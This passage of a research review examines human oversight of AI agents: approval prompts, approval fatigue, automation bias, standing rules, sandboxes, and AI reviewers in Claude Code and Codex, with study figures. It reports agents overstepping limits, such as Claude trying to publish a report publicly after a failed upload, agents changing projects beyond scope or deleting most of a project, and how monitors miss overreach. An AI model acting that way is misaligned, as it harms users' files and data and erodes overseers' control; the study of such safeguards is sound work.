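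In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of letting an AI tutor see a learner's work from the effect of letting it speak unasked. They randomly assigned 117 adults to one of three versions of the tutor and had them solve calculus problems on paper for 35 minutes. The first version couldn't see the paper and spoke only when the learner asked for help. The second could see the paper through a phone camera but still waited to be asked. The third could see the paper and speak unasked.

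The third tutor checked the page at regular intervals and waited by default. It could point out a clear and consequential error immediately, but it could offer a hint to a stuck learner only if the same step stayed unresolved for some time. A pause in writing didn't count as being stuck.

The tutor waited after 96 percent of its 5,047 checks. It sent 167 messages without being asked, about four per learner, and 157 of them pointed out errors. On a seven-point scale, learners who received these messages mostly agreed that the messages supported their progress (5.5 on average) and disagreed that the messages interrupted their work (2.5). Of the 40 people who used this tutor, 12 wanted it to step in more, and 11 of those 12 had already received unasked help. One learner wanted the tutor to point out mistakes without being asked, but not to give the next step.

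Test scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of 9 across the whole sample. The researchers detected no difference between the three tutors, though they could have missed one smaller than about 0.9 points. Learners liked the help they hadn't asked for, but the study doesn't show that they learned more from it. Four short messages may be too few to change a test score.

People can like an AI less when it offers help too often. In *Need Help?*, 90 percent of the students who used one version that made suggestions unprompted preferred it to a chatbot that waited to be asked. Only 47 percent preferred a more persistent version, which made more suggestions at shorter intervals. Its users' scores still improved, so measuring performance alone would not have shown that the extra suggestions annoyed them.

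Timing also matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to the programming software of 15 professional developers for five days of normal work. It made 229 unasked offers to improve their code. When it offered a review just after a developer had committed code (saved a finished set of changes), developers took up 52 percent of the offers. When it offered more help just after a developer had rejected an AI edit, they took up 31 percent and dismissed 62 percent. One developer compared those offers to advertising. The sample is small, but the result fits Horvitz's claim that how disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing.

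Developers also ignore many offers. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 interventions that another coding assistant made without being asked. Users engaged with 53 percent of them, ignored or didn't notice 35 percent, and found their work disrupted by the other 12 percent.

Horvitz assumed that when the user doesn't want help, asking first usually does less harm than acting. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found that this may not be true of harm to people's pride. They asked 571 full-time workers in the US to imagine preparing a presentation with an AI add-on. In one version the worker asked for help, in another the AI offered to help, and in a third it had already made a draft. The workers then rated how much the help made them doubt their own competence. The average rating was 2.47 when the worker asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered,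 and 2.84 when it had already made a draft. The last two did not differ significantly.

An approval step may therefore do little to make unasked help feel less insulting. But participants only imagined the situation, and the worker in the story could ignore the unwanted draft, so it did no damage. If the AI had sent the draft to a client, asking first would have prevented harm, even if the worker still felt insulted.

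People may mind an AI starting unasked less when they have set the conditions themselves. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles with help from a program that always found the shortest solution. In one mode, they pressed a button when they wanted the program to make some moves. In the other, they chose an idle time in advance, such as ten seconds, and the program stepped in whenever they had done nothing for that long. Both modes charged them for time and for each move the program made, and let them stop the program partway. They performed about equally well in both, but viewed the AI more positively when they used the timer.

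### What agents now start by themselves

Many agents that companies now advertise as proactive or always-on work much like that timer. A person writes a rule, and the software starts a task whenever the rule applies. Google writes that Gemini can take "proactive action" and also that it works "under your direction", and both can be true if the user gave the direction earlier.

Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (May 2026) introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs on Google's servers and keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Users can give it recurring tasks, such as checking each month's credit card statement for new subscription fees. The announcement also described Daily Brief, which has more freedom to choose. Once the user turns it on, it searches their email and calendar, decides what is urgent and suggests next steps. Because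 it mainly reads and reports, a poor choice does little harm beyond a missed item or a wasted minute.

OpenAI and AWS offer similar features. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can run tasks once or repeatedly, watch for changes and respond to certain events. For example, a user can ask it to tell them when a package arrives. CMOtech, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI limits these tasks to one run an hour. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) announced agents that do monitoring for office workers and deliver the results to a feed.

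Some agents can act as well as report. Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* gives the example of an agent that monitors hotel prices and automatically rebooks when they drop. Microsoft also promises that the user always controls the final decision. For both to be true, the agent would have to ask before it rebooks, or the user would need a way to reverse the booking.

In *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google promises that its phone agent for ordering food or booking rides starts only when the user tells it to and stops when the task is finished.

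A rule the user wrote in advance removes much of the uncertainty Horvitz describes about what the user wants, but it adds the risk that the user has since changed their mind. For example, someone who told an agent in March to switch their booking to any cheaper hotel may have promised by June to meet a friend at the original one.

Coding agents can start work from a stored instruction. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a task that starts at 2am every night, picks the top bug from a list, attempts a fix and drafts the change for someone to review. According to Anthropic's documentation, a schedule, a message from another program or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub can start such a task. A colleague who proposes a code change could therefore start an agent that someone else configured. Whatever the agent does on GitHub appears under the name of the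 person who configured it, even if that person is away at the time.

Anthropic also separates starting a task from approving its results. Claude follows the stored instruction, but that instruction doesn't count as the user's consent to any action during the run. A second AI model allows or blocks many of the actions that would otherwise need approval. Some actions still require a person's approval, and the run waits until someone answers.

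### Who decides during a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each one as made by the user or by Claude.

On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges. Each instruction from the user led to around ten actions by Claude, and sometimes more than 100.

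Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. Users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task also had longer runs than novices, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with about five, and their sessions succeeded more often. Experts may give more precise instructions that Claude can follow for longer, although the study can't establish that this is the reason.

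The percentages depend on what the classifier counts as a decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that such classifiers are hard to validate on long sessions. The study leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity, so it can't show who decides when nobody is there to send instructions. It also doesn't measure approval, so a command that Claude chose and the user then had to allow would still count as Claude's decision.

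## What do people catch when they must approve each action?

When an agent chooses most of the operations in a task, as Claude does in a typical coding session, an approval prompt may be the user's last chance to prevent a mistake. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) analysed 21 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask users to approve operations while the agent works. These prompts protect users only if the users notice when a request is wrong, and several experiments in 2026 measured how often they do.

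### What a prompt asks of a person

To judge a request properly, a person has to know what they authorised, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how the steps in between connect the two. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but a few steps earlier the agent copied the full invoice rows into that file, so sending it would break the user's restriction.

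An ordinary approval prompt shows only the next step, so the user has to remember a restriction they may have typed an hour ago and find out for themselves what a file contains.

People can also approve work in larger pieces. Before an agent arranges a trip, the user might approve a plan that lists the proposed flights and hotels. With per-action approval, the user allows or denies each operation, such as paying for a particular room. The user can also review the finished itinerary. A plan shows how the steps fit together, but the agent may not follow it. A request to approve one action is more precise but covers only that step. The finished itinerary shows what the agent did, but the user sees it only after the agent has paid for the room.

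Many people combine these methods. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits beforehand, plan together with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest of the 2026 experiments tested per-action approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with review by a second AI model, which the company made the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August.

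A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also counted the commands on which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table is calculated from its figures.

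| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Automated review missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But people might do better as a second check if automated review handled most of the routine prompts.

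The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation, but the two figures also compare different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

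Another limit of the experiment is that the testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 82 percent of the 107 who answered that part said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may therefore catch more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands when their own files are at stake. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

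Anthropic was also studying its own product, which its announcement recommends. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated review blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The exact gap between people and software is therefore uncertain, but human approval would have to work several times better on real projects to be reliable protection.

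### How to read a 97 percent approval rate

Outside the experiment, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether people catch dangerous requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 970, or 97 percent. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would also approve 97 percent, but would stop only about one of the dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which requests should have been refused, which we know for the experiment with the testers but not for the usage figures.

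Users may also save their attention for requests that seem to need it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer who approves every request to read a file with little thought but carefully checks every request to delete one could have a very high approval rate and still be fairly careful.

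But these are self-reports. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default, with some overlap. If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, they would probably have blocked far more than 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Either the testers were very different from the people who gave these answers, or people read less carefully than they think.

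### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many operations in a row. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One developer they interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

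A tired user can keep clicking through permission prompts or turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. Those sessions contribute few or no prompts to the 97 percent figure, so it mostly describes people who leave the prompts on.

Many accounts of damage involve users who had turned off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. The paper classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The confirmed harm included overwritten source code, wiped drives and leaked passwords. In the reports that made clear whether the user could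 recover, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly permanent.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

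The 80 reports of automatic approval suggest that frequent prompts can lead users to stop reviewing actions altogether. Zhong and colleagues found that users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of questions per session. Stricter protection can also lead users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled the tool's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The 80 reports don't show how well people read prompts, because those users had none to read.

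These counts can't show how often approval fails, because people post when an agent erases their work but rarely when they read a prompt and press "deny". Many reports had several causes. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168, and failures in the software that connects the model to the user's files contributed to 218.

Asking more questions could make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model in which each question uses up some of that attention. In this model, an agent that asks about everything can let through more harm than one that asks about fewer operations. This result comes from a calculation, not a test on people, but the drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

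### Four versions of the same prompt

People approve bad requests out of fatigue, but they may also lack the information to recognise them. Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user in the scenario had stated.

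The first screen gave a short description of the action, as an ordinary prompt does. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and summed up their combined effect in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, the user would read that the agent built the attachment from the raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The user would still have to decide whether this broke the rule.

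| Screen | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Approvals of bad requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while approvals of legitimate requests fell by only 6. People therefore became better at telling the two apart, rather than just refusing more often.

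Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it differently reduced bad approvals from 39 to 29 out of 120, but this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for the task, the length of the workflow and other factors, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The organised screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens.

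Better decisions took more work. Decisions with the organised screen took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and the workload score rose from 27 to 43, though the screen was about five seconds faster per decision than the full log. At that rate, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 28 more minutes on them. Few people who already find prompts tiresome would accept the extra time for every file an agent edits.

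Even with the plainest screen, the volunteers refused 45 percent of the bad requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers blocked. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the volunteers only had to review requests, and half of those requests were bad. The testers also had code to write, and they saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real users are in a situation more like the testers', so a better screen might help them less than it helped the volunteers.

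### When an agent offers more than the user asked for

Overreach is an operation that goes beyond what the user asked for. It can look helpful, and it doesn't have to be dangerous or break an explicit rule to be a mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied overreach with people outside the software industry. In one part of the experiment, 34 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 operations. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach. The prompts described each operation in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient.

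Participants approved 94 percent of the necessary operations and 40 percent of the overreaching requests (96 of 238). Their answers varied widely with the kind of request.

| What the agent asked to do | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
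| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Yan counted an operation as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. Some participants may have deliberately approved the phone call, which a traveller might find useful, or, less often, the insurance or the lounge pass. So at most 40 percent of the overreaching operations were approved by people who would have objected had they noticed. Without the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32 percent.

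A third of participants let the agent read their private messages or permanently delete a work document, which is harder to explain away. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. No real money or messages were at stake, so people might have guarded their own accounts more closely.

### Approving plans and finished work

If people tire of small decisions, designers could ask them to make fewer, larger ones. Usage data give this idea some support. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be right. But a plan also contains many choices that a user could reasonably want to change, so users may reject one to ask for a revision rather than because they caught a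 mistake.

Other evidence on plans is less encouraging. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82 percent of the plans. They also interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or just passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to check the code instead. One of them had skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes of trouble. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

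Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry it out. One practitioner had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out of the code. Felder and colleagues built a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets users comment on specific parts. They tested it with 16 developers, who felt more in control than with ordinary plans but, as with the approval screens, spent longer on the review.

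People also miss errors when they review finished work, although they can at least see what the agent has produced. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects (one attempt had no usable result) and handed in the other 43.

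Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, fixing 57 percent of the hidden defects compared with 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

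Participants also became more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, one success may be enough to make people relax, which would be a problem with agents that are usually right.

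Reading the agent's whole history doesn't easily solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. The same researchers designed a display to help people find errors, but it improved people's confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

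### Automation bias

Approval fatigue builds up over many decisions, but people can also trust a machine too much the first time it gives an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

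*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual medical sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

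The doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in.

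Fatigue from repeated prompts is unlikely to explain the result, because the doctors had only six cases and over 12 minutes for each. Using the AI was also optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. An important limitation of the trial as a measure of automation bias is that the comparison group received correct AI advice rather than no advice. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the other doctors' loss of correct advice, as well as the harm from the errors.

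A later trial suggests that warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a rating and a traffic-light colour that the researchers derived from three AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the uncertainty was wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). People can use cues like these to decide which answers to examine closely.

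Effort also affects whether people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to fix its errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Approval prompts can also make refusing more work than approving, since allowing an operation takes one click, while refusing it may mean finding another way to do the job.

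But people sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy as they used advice from an AI system. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, which the public did in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in about 4 percent. People who approve actions can make the same mistake. With the most informative of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused 14 percent of the legitimate requests and still approved 24 percent of the bad ones.

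## Can standing rules or a second AI do the approving?

People who must approve every action let many bad ones through, partly because there are so many to approve. Coding agents now combine three ways to ask less often. With a standing rule, the user decides in advance about a whole kind of operation. In a restricted workspace, the agent acts freely but can reach only certain files and websites, which limits the damage from a mistake. With automated review, a second AI model decides whether an operation may go ahead.

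### Standing rules

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets an operation run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user every time, and a deny rule blocks the operation. If several rules match the same command, deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each one is. For example, if a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that only lists the files stored there, Claude still can't run it.

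A rule is more dependable than an instruction in the conversation. If a user tells Claude "don't push" (don't upload changes to the shared copy of the code), the automated reviewer blocks uploads. But Anthropic warns that this protection can disappear if Claude Code drops the message while condensing a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule when users need a guarantee.

Many of the rules people write are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed any command that runs a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. It is unclear whether the 5 and 43 percent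 are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had in effect allowed everything.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that "a sizable minority" let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with every protection switched off.

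Other users skip writing rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts. Clicking "don't ask again" during a task is weak evidence of what someone will want later. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so tools shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

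The software practitioners in their October 2026 study did have firm views about some kinds of access. Of the 107 who answered the questions about access, 98 percent were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other requests, and 69 percent were less willing to let it delete files. About 62 percent would never give it sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrator rights. Many of these limits could become deny rules. About half of the practitioners already set limits before an agent starts, and 56 percent wanted finer controls. But 22 percent refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

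People outside the software industry are more likely to think in terms of "spending money" or "deleting something" than commands, so software has to work out which tools a rule covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the rest. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

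### Restricted workspaces

In a restricted workspace, usually called a sandbox, the computer's operating system prevents the agent from reaching files or websites outside set limits, so no one has to judge each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use.

The workspace has to limit the agent's access to both files and the network. An agent with free access to the network could send private files to a stranger, and one with free access to files could change the settings that confine it.

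These limits take work to maintain. Each new tool may need its own exception, and many ordinary jobs, such as downloading a software library, need the network. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that an agent allowed to edit a project can still damage it.

A workspace boundary also doesn't restrict an agent to what the user wanted. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, without crossing a boundary.

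### One command through Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines rules with automated review, and users can add a sandbox. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal on every plan, but administrators can switch it off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example that shows how it works. A user asks Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and copies may exist both on the user's computer and on a server that colleagues share. Claude lists the branches on the server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and issues a command to delete them. Claude Code then handles the command in this order:

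1. It checks the user's rules. A deny rule stops the deletion, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets it run without review. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.
2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code checks whether the action only reads something or edits a file in the project folder. It allows most such actions automatically. Listing the branches passes this check, but deleting them doesn't.
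3. The reviewing model then judges the deletion. It blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
4. Claude receives the reason for the block and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. To lift the block, the user has to name the action and its target, such as the particular branches to delete. This approval normally covers only that one action.
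5. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in the session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Once the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

The last step needs a person to answer a prompt. If Claude is running unattended and can't show one, it skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of the task.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and most of Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The drawback is that the reviewer has less information. If Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked it up or made it up.

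When an AI's first approach fails, the next one it tries isn't always safer. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

People who refuse a request may object to the goal, not just the method. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had set. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path after a block without trying to get around it, but refusing one command doesn't show which alternatives the user would accept.

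### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
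|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, or about one in 250, but it also lets more overreach through. A wrong block usually leads to a single retry, since Claude can try something else.

The 17 percent figure is less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also drew the 52 from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

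In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

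### How OpenAI's Codex does it

Codex relies more on the restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, on a user's own computer Codex can by default edit files only in the current project and has no network access. It works freely within those limits and asks before going beyond them. The request goes to the user unless they have chosen automated review, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the workspace limits stay the same.

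| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions that no rule settles, apart from reading and edits within the project | Only actions that need approval, such as those outside the workspace |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and most of the agent's commands | The user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, and its visible updates |
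| What happens after repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Codex stops work on the request after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| How the user can overrule a block | By naming the action and its target in a message | By approving one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can refuse again |

The first row matters most for mistakes inside a project. Claude Code's reviewer checks a shell command that deletes files in the project folder, while Codex can run such a command without review if the workspace permits it. But Codex protects the folder that holds the project's saved history, so the user can usually restore earlier versions.

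Codex's reviewer also grades requests by risk. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests, approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

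So the workspace removed most of the possible questions, and the reviewer removed nearly all the rest. The ratios would differ with other work or other limits, and they don't show whether the 713 approvals were correct. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach in a separate test. Anthropic tested its reviewer on real cases, so the two companies' figures can't show which reviewer is better.

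### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file would score 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

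Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval seem worse than it is. Auto mode could also seem worse than it is, because it lets Claude work for longer and so gives it more chances to do harm.

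The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and six in each contained serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the software flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for auto mode. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. A more reliable test would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm across all their sessions.

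### Yan's three designs

Yan assigned people at random, at least at first. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through the previous section's 18-action day, which included seven cases of overreach. One of the three groups was the 34 people who approved every action.

A second group of 44 participants had help from a reviewing model, which had judged each action before the study. The model could allow an action or pass it to the participant, but couldn't block one. It allowed eight necessary actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.

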